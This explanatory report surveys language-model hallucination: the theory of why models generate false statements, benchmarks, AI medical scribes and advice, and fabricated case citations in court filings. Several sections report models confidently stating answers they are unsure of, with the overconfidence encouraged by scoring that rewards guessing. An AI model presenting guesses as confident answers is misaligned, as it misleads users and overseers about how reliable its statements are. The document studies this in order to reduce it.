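Unlike a sepsis score, a language model's answer can be wrong in any of its sentences, and a false sentence usually reads like a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which leaves out unsupported statements that happen to be true. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and the definition doesn't count that correct guess as a hallucination, even though nobody should rely on it.

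Some theorists define hallucination much more broadly. In a 2024 mathematical framework, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala treat as a fact anything that could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from. According to *Innovation* (2026), this means that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

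### Forms of hallucination

The best-known kind of false statement is an invented fact or source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

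A model can also cite a real source and misdescribe it, for example by attributing a rule to a judgment that rejected it. This error is harder to catch than an invented source, because a reader who looks up the title will find that the source exists.

Language models can produce false statements by repeating information that was once true. In 2018, an amendment to an Indian statute largely took away judges' discretion over whether to make a party carry out a contract. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) suggest in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* that models still apply the old rule because so many judgments follow it, even if their training data includes the new one. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers could test the chatbots only from outside.

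Finally, a model may accept a false premise in the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six fairly small open models on concepts that do not exist. The models wrongly said a concept existed 16.2% of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that assumes it exists. Overall rates of these errors ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined more often to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often for real ones.

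Omissions are a different kind of error. If a summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may still be true, so checking each sentence against the record will not reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer has to start from the record and ask what the summary should have included. Measures that count false statements miss omissions, and a model can score better on those measures by writing less.

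### How training produces fluent text

Developers first split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is much larger for a probability of 1% than for one of 50%.

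If the training collection contains thousands of obituaries in which a date follows the words "was born on", the model soon learns to give nearly all the probability at that point to dates, because giving it to anything else would increase the training penalty. It can do this without learning which date belongs to which person. To learn a particular person's birth date, it needs text about that person, and there may be little or none. For someone missing from the collection, the penalty is lowest if the model spreads its probability over all the plausible dates.

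A language model writes by picking one token after another, so it picks a birthday for an unknown person just as it does for Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many documents. For Einstein, one date is far more probable than the rest, while for the unknown person hundreds of dates are about equally probable. The reader sees only the date the model picked, not these probabilities.

### Why generating is harder than classifying

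Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that language models produce false statements because training fits them to the statistics of language. In their view, this would happen even if the training data contained no mistakes, and it is not caused by writing one token at a time.

The argument compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. The test for the simpler task is half true statements, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

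share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the threshold and how often real statements do.

Suppose 100 people are equally likely to come up, each with one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 20. It gives each learned birthday a probability of 1 in 100, and each possible date for the other 20 people a probability of 1 in 36,500. The threshold is 1 in 36,400, so the model accepts the 80 birthdays it learned and rejects everything else, including the 20 true birthdays it didn't learn. It misclassifies 20% of the true half of the test, or 10% of the whole. Doubling that and subtracting |*V*|/|*E*|, which is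 0.3 percentage points, gives a minimum of 19.7% false statements. The actual share is 19.9%, because a fifth of the model's statements are about the 20 people whose birthdays it didn't learn, and nearly all of those are wrong.

The general proof covers both kinds of misclassification. If a model classifies a false statement as true, it gives that statement a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it classifies a true statement as false, it gives that statement too little probability, and the rest goes to other statements, mostly errors when errors greatly outnumber truths.

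The theorem does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of language and its *δ* is large. The theorem applies to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. That training pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

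### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model errs on facts like birthdays depends on how many are missing from its training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear there only once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people mentioned only once, the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about that high. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many others are missing, and the theorem does not imply that the model will get those particular facts wrong.

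The guarantee is weaker for small training sets. One of the terms that Kalai and colleagues subtract from the 20% is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. That assumption fits the page on which a judgment begins well, but not a drug's effects, which a model can partly infer from related drugs.

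Language models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3. Models receive such a word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, and they can fail on questions unlike anything in it.

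### Scoring rules that reward guessing

After the initial training, developers refine a model in a stage called post-training, which could in principle teach it to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but sometimes less than for an answer containing a hallucination.

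Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Someone whose answer has a probability *c* of being right can then expect to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so declining is better.

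Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One guesses on those 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong, and the other declines to answer them.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
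| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties for wrong answers, because a model that declines to answer would still rank lower on the leaderboards if only a few specialist tests rewarded declining. Their paper shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise wrong answers whatever the leaderboards do.

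The rule also works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI's average rating was 9.1, and in 19 of the 60 cases it gave a wrong verdict with a rating of 9 or 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave 4 such verdicts. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive ruling, which may have raised the ratings. But a model this overconfident would keep answering at a confidence threshold of 75%. It would lose points for its errors, but its behaviour would not change unless developers also trained it on the penalty.

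### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval reduces the model's need to recall facts. The system turns the user's question into a search of a database or the web, selects some passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This can supply facts that were missing from the training data or have changed since, but each step can still fail.

The search may return the wrong document. Its results depend partly on what the model has already learned, since a model that misreads an acronym will search for the wrong thing. A retrieved passage can also cover the right subject but the wrong country, patient group or product version.

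A system can retrieve a document that is genuine and relevant but out of date. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, and in late 2024 it recalled that judgment. A system that retrieves the 2022 judgment and quotes it accurately will still mislead its user unless it also finds the later decision. John and colleagues tested three products on ten problems about the amendment and related changes. Perplexity, which searches the web for each question, got six right, ChatGPT got seven and Meta AI got five. Ten problems are too few to rank the products, which also use different models, but live search clearly did not solve the problem of superseded law.

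Even when given the right document, a model may add a claim that the document does not support. The software company Vectara tests for this by having models summarise documents. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives mid-2026 hallucination rates on that test of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. A link to a real document can make an unsupported claim look supported, so a reader has to check that the document backs the claim as well as that it exists.

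### Factuality in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) separately measures what models can recall and how often they answer wrongly when they could have declined. It tested 36 models, without documents or tools, on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics in six fields, including health and law, and instructed them to answer only if they were confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

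Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all answers that are wrong. The table gives the hallucination rate and the share of all questions answered wrongly, with some values calculated from the other published figures.

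| Model | Date of result | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

The latest row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised question set that dropped questions most models could already answer. Most models score lower on it, so an easier test does not explain the improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and the main score. It gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier because it got more questions right, but it was no more likely to decline to answer when it could not give the right answer.

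Other recent models also tend to answer rather than decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%), and the two changes cancelled out in the main score. Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

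Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates in December 2026, at 4%. At that rate, a model gives at most about 40 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 120 for Fable 5.2. But neither Gemini model was among the top three on the main score, which implies that they answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 may suit people who can easily check its answers, but others may be better off with a model that declines to answer more often. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

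Models that recall facts well do not always work well with documents. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Claude Opus 4.7 a main score of 26 and GPT-5.5 a score of 20, but GPT-5.5 ranked higher on Vectara's summaries. Because the *AA-Omniscience* questions are deliberately hard and the models cannot look anything up, the error rates do not predict how often a chatbot with web search will be wrong on everyday questions.

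### Lower averages and rare mistakes

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that hallucinations had generally become less likely over the previous year, but that no combination of methods made models reliable enough for critical domains. The later benchmark results are consistent with that decline, though Fable 5.2 still gave wrong answers 12% of the time.

If people keep asking the same questions, a lower average error rate means fewer wrong answers, but the worst mistakes may not become rarer. Suppose 95% of questions concern common matters and 5% concern obscure ones, and a new model cuts the error rate on common questions from 6% to 2% but leaves it at 40% on obscure ones. The overall rate falls by about half, from 7.7% to 3.9%, but a person with an obscure question is as likely as before to get a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this pattern,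 because errors should concentrate on facts that rarely appear in text.

A small test can miss a rare mistake. If a deployer checks 300 answers and finds no dangerous error, the true rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass this check about one time in twenty. The number of errors can also rise as a model becomes more accurate, if people use it more. A model that is wrong 2% of the time gives 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If its error rate falls to 0.5% but people ask it 10,000 questions, it gives 50.

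Whether a model should answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it has at least a 99% chance of being right. Being right 95% of the time would be an excellent result on most benchmarks, but here an answer with a 95% chance of being right would do more harm on average than no answer.

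## Language models in medical notes and medical advice

How much harm a language model's mistake does in medicine depends on who reads the output, what they do with it, and whether they know enough to notice the mistake. A doctor who reads a model's draft notes from an appointment was there and can check them against memory. A doctor who asks a model for advice is often dealing with a case outside their specialty. A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache may have no medical knowledge and may be the only person who sees the answer.

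### Words that nobody spoke

Many clinics use AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation, then use a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. Colleagues who were not at the appointment rely on the signed note when they prescribe drugs or plan treatment.

The speech-to-text step can introduce errors before a note is written. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. In April and May 2023 they ran it on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In 187 of the recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the transcript also described mixing softened butter in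 a large bowl.

Most of the invented passages were harmless, but 38% of the affected transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. The true rate of invention may have been higher than 1.4%, because the researchers looked for text that changed between two runs of the same recording and so missed any invented text that was the same in both.

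Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper was more likely to invent text when a recording had longer silences. After the researchers adjusted for pauses, number of words and demographic differences, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

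Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 still produced invented text. Services from five competing companies produced nothing comparable on the same recordings. But the researchers had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether competitors fail on recordings that Whisper handles correctly.

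Later versions of Whisper can still produce text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same model on a different set of clips. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran cut this to 27%. Appointments include silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest, but these rates vary too much with the choice of clips to be used to predict how often a scribe would invent text during an appointment.

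Ordinary transcription errors are also more common for people with aphasia. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services and found that every one had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one provider, Google, has since replaced its model.

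Once a clinician's memory of a visit fades, the only way to check a doubtful sentence in the transcript is to listen to a recording. The Associated Press (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* that Nabla had built a medical scribe on Whisper, which more than 30,000 clinicians used, and that it deleted the original audio to protect patients' data.

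### What AI scribes add, omit and misattribute

More errors can enter when the language model condenses the transcript into a note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from one AI system and found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. At that invention rate, about one in four 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention, assuming inventions occur independently.

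Omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing from the draft. A colleague who reads the signed note a year later cannot make that check without having heard the conversation.

Official tests in Ontario, Canada, found errors in every approved AI scribe. The province's procurement agency sent vendors two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 9 of the 20 approved scribes invented information, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned or a statement that no masses were found. Notes from 12 scribes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.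 *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, also found at least one omission by each product.

The Ontario figures are shares of products, not of notes, and two consultations are too few to estimate how often any product makes errors. The vendors generated the notes without the evaluators watching, so they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The agency gave accuracy only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario. It set no minimum mark for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on it and still be approved.

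The consultant Will Falk objected that the audit's evaluation was several years old and that newer scribes were better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, so many of the products had probably changed before the audit appeared in May 2026. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that doctors make any final decisions (CP24, 2026). But the Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

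A scribe can also transcribe words correctly but attribute them to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that misidentifying the speaker can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another draft included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to talk about someone else.

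AI scribes can copy an interpreter's errors into the medical note, and even a clinician who remembers the appointment perfectly can miss them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments in which an interpreter made 20 errors, 10 of them in relaying what the patient said. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into the note, including 8 of the 10 that affected the patient's words. The other carried 12, including all 10 that affected the patient's words. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language heard the same wrong translation, so the note would match what the clinician remembers.

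### Why audits of scribes disagree

Error rates for AI scribes depend heavily on how auditors count errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. The audit began with 13,678 possible errors, kept the 5,898 that seemed important, and had two AI models try to refute each one, leaving 618. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes contained a verified failure. In one consultation, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received.

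Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit but 54% to 86% in others. Much of the gap could come from how many other errors each audit counted. Suppose 100 notes contain 15 omissions. If auditors also count 50 other errors, omissions are 23% of the total, but if they count only 5 others, omissions are 75%. The results are much closer when measured as the share of notes with omissions, which was 15.4% in *One note in three* and 18% in the one other study that counted this way.

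The number of omissions an audit finds also depends on who or what checks the notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on notes with one fact deliberately removed. A check using a single request to a model flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2% of the others. Audits that rely on AI models may therefore undercount omissions, as may hospitals that use one model to check another's notes. Clinicians' audits of their own notes found inventions and omissions to be infrequent in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, but such audits can also miss omissions because clinicians cannot report the absence of a detail they have forgotten.

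### Advice to clinicians

When a clinician asks a language model about a patient, the answer may lead to a test, a new drug or a decision to wait. The clinician can reject a suggestion that looks wrong, and a pharmacist or specialist may catch a mistake later. They are less likely to notice that the model left out a suggestion it should have made, because an incomplete answer can look complete.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure both kinds of error. They released a heavily revised version in 2026. The benchmark uses 100 cases based on written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The researchers altered details to protect patients' identities and wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that should not affect the advice.

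For these cases they compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms, using World Health Organization definitions of how serious a harm is. A model makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three physicians rated 1, or leaves out an action that all three rated 9.

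In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

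The researchers tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before answering. The systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among the four. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice had not changed.

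In the first version of the benchmark, even the best models risked severe harm in about one case in 11, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The revision changed both the scoring and the models, so the drop to 2.9% does not measure progress.

The study measured potential harm in test cases. Nobody received treatment because of these answers, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading the rates as real-world rates of clinical events. The scoring was also strict, as an AI grader compared each answer with the list of actions and often recorded an omission when the answer only implied an action. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting.

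The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, but AI graders are not always this reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different language models acting as judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. A detailed list of actions that physicians have already rated probably leaves a grader much less room for judgement.

The researchers also found that if the doctor did nothing, there was a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models. Doing nothing can produce only errors of omission, so a severe omission was possible in only those 37% of cases. If about 80% of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, and they fell in separate cases, it missed an essential action in roughly half of the cases that required one.

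### Physicians with and without a model

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians to find out how much a model helps. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two they could use the internet and medical references but no AI, for two they had access to GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI. They still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, partly because the physicians left out some of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. Those who used it exchanged messages with it only 1.8 times per case on average. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the result would have scored higher than either the plans or the advice alone, evidently because each included useful steps that the other lacked.

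A physician may leave out a suggestion for good reason, for example because it is too obvious to write down or not worth the trouble for the patient. The scoring favours complete plans and cannot fully allow for such omissions. The study is good evidence that access to GPT-5.4 improved written plans, but it did not test whether patients would have fared better. It took place in April 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

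### Advice to the public

When someone asks a chatbot about their symptoms, the answer can affect whether they call an ambulance, wait a week or take something they already have at home. They may be the only person who reads it, and unless they also see a clinician, no one else can catch a mistake.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested how well people make medical decisions with a model's help. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for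 most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

The models were very good at naming relevant conditions when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but much less successful when a participant was involved.

| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 95% |
| By the model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
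| By the participant, in the final answer | under 35% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the models enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only partial information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. A doctor would normally ask about them, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

The models' answers also caused problems. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

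Participants also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

Participants who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients would have predicted these results. In some cases, models scored above 80% on related exam questions, but their users got fewer than 20% of their answers right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, 61% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition.

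The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer, or might be too frightened to do either. The data come from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three tested.

### Triage tests and a case of bromide poisoning

Tests of newer consumer products have mostly used written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the standard set by physicians. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

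Written cases can overstate or understate how well a chatbot performs in ordinary use. They state the important symptoms clearly, which a worried person might not do, but in ordinary use a chatbot can ask questions. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. That figure also does not show how many people followed the answers.

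*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known published injury linked to chatbot use. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, and doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide.

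The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they did not know what he asked or exactly what it answered. Based on the dates, they thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

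Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer the man received may have been true. If it resembled the answer the doctors got, the problem was that it didn't include a health warning.

### A web search, a tired clinician or no care

Defenders reply that these tools should be compared with what a patient might rely on without AI, whether a web search, a tired clinician or nothing at all, rather than with a perfect doctor. The evidence for this reply varies by use.

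Clinicians' own notes are imperfect. Fox and colleagues report that the clinician-written notes in public datasets differ materially from the transcripts of the same consultations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with an AI draft and a clinician's note from the same appointment. The AI drafts scored 37.1 out of 40 overall and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The drafts were more thorough (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94) but slightly less accurate (4.67, compared with 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an AI scribe may leave out less than a clinician does and make slightly more errors.

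The reply is strongest for advice to clinicians. Generalists in the NOHARM study wrote better plans with AI than without it, and patients in many places wait a long time to see a specialist. The comparison with doing nothing is less persuasive, because a primary care doctor who cannot reach a specialist usually still does something.

Bean and colleagues directly compared language models with web search for use by the public, and the 2024 models did no better. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone may not help much, because the older ones could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. To help people more, a model would have to ask better questions and make its most important advice harder to overlook. Newer models may do both, but tests on written cases cannot show whether they do.

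None of these studies compared using a chatbot with getting no care among people who had no other source of help. Even an unreliable chatbot could benefit these people if it sent enough of those with serious symptoms to a hospital they would not otherwise have visited. But it could harm people who would have gone to hospital if it had not reassured them. The man who ate sodium bromide would probably have eaten ordinary table salt without the chatbot's answer.

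## Language models in court filings and judicial work

A court filing, unlike a chatbot's advice to a patient, goes to a judge and usually to an opponent looking for mistakes, and both can look up the law it relies on.

Courts in the United States, England, India and many other countries follow precedent, so one court's ruling on a legal question guides or binds later courts that face the same question. A lawyer cites a case to show the judge that another court has already decided the point and where to read the decision. If the judge believes a false citation, a party may lose the case because of a rule that no court ever made. The judge's ruling can then become a precedent that other lawyers cite.

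### Invented cases, invented quotations and misused cases

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material, the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

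Castel attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as an example, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research databases, then both added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer over invented cases, so the fake does not seem to have misled anyone since.

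An invented case is the easiest false citation to expose, because a search for it finds nothing or a different case, but it can still look convincing. Cronkite News (2025) reports that invented citations in an Arizona Social Security appeal carried the initials of real federal judges. The judge in the appeal found that 12 of the 19 cases cited were fabricated, misleading or unsupported.

An invented quotation from a real case takes longer to find than an invented case, because the reader has to open the case and search its text. In a personal injury case described in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented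 them, and in May 2026 fined the lawyer $1,000. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion.

The hardest error to find is a real quotation used to support a proposition that the case does not support. Suppose a judgment contains the sentence "a landlord may enter without notice", but only where the judge is summarising the losing side's argument. If a brief quotes the sentence as the court's rule, searches would confirm that the case and the words exist, and someone would have to read the surrounding pages to find the error. A judge may also find it hard to tell whether software caused the error, because lawyers misrepresented precedents long before language models existed and often disagree in good faith about what a case decided.

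A single filing can contain all of these errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *As Colossal a Collection of Excuses and Projection* (2025) quotes a Florida judge who found fabricated citations, missing quotations and irrelevant cases in one motion. Social Science Space analyzed Charlotin's database up to mid-December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Fabricated cases may appear most often partly because they are the easiest to catch.

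### Invented cases on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. In late 2025, the city's lawyers filed two briefs that together cited four nonexistent cases, and Withers's lawyers filed one that cited two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained how this happened in its order of 8 June 2026.

The city's lead lawyer, a partner, had used research software built for the states where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. The firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify the output, but the partner had not followed it. Withers's lead lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts and told the court they did not know what a hallucinated case was. Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe this. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the briefs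 but who had not checked the citations.

Judge Aycock discovered the fake cases when the court could not locate them. All four lawyers learned from the judge that their own briefs cited fake cases, so neither side had pointed out the other's.

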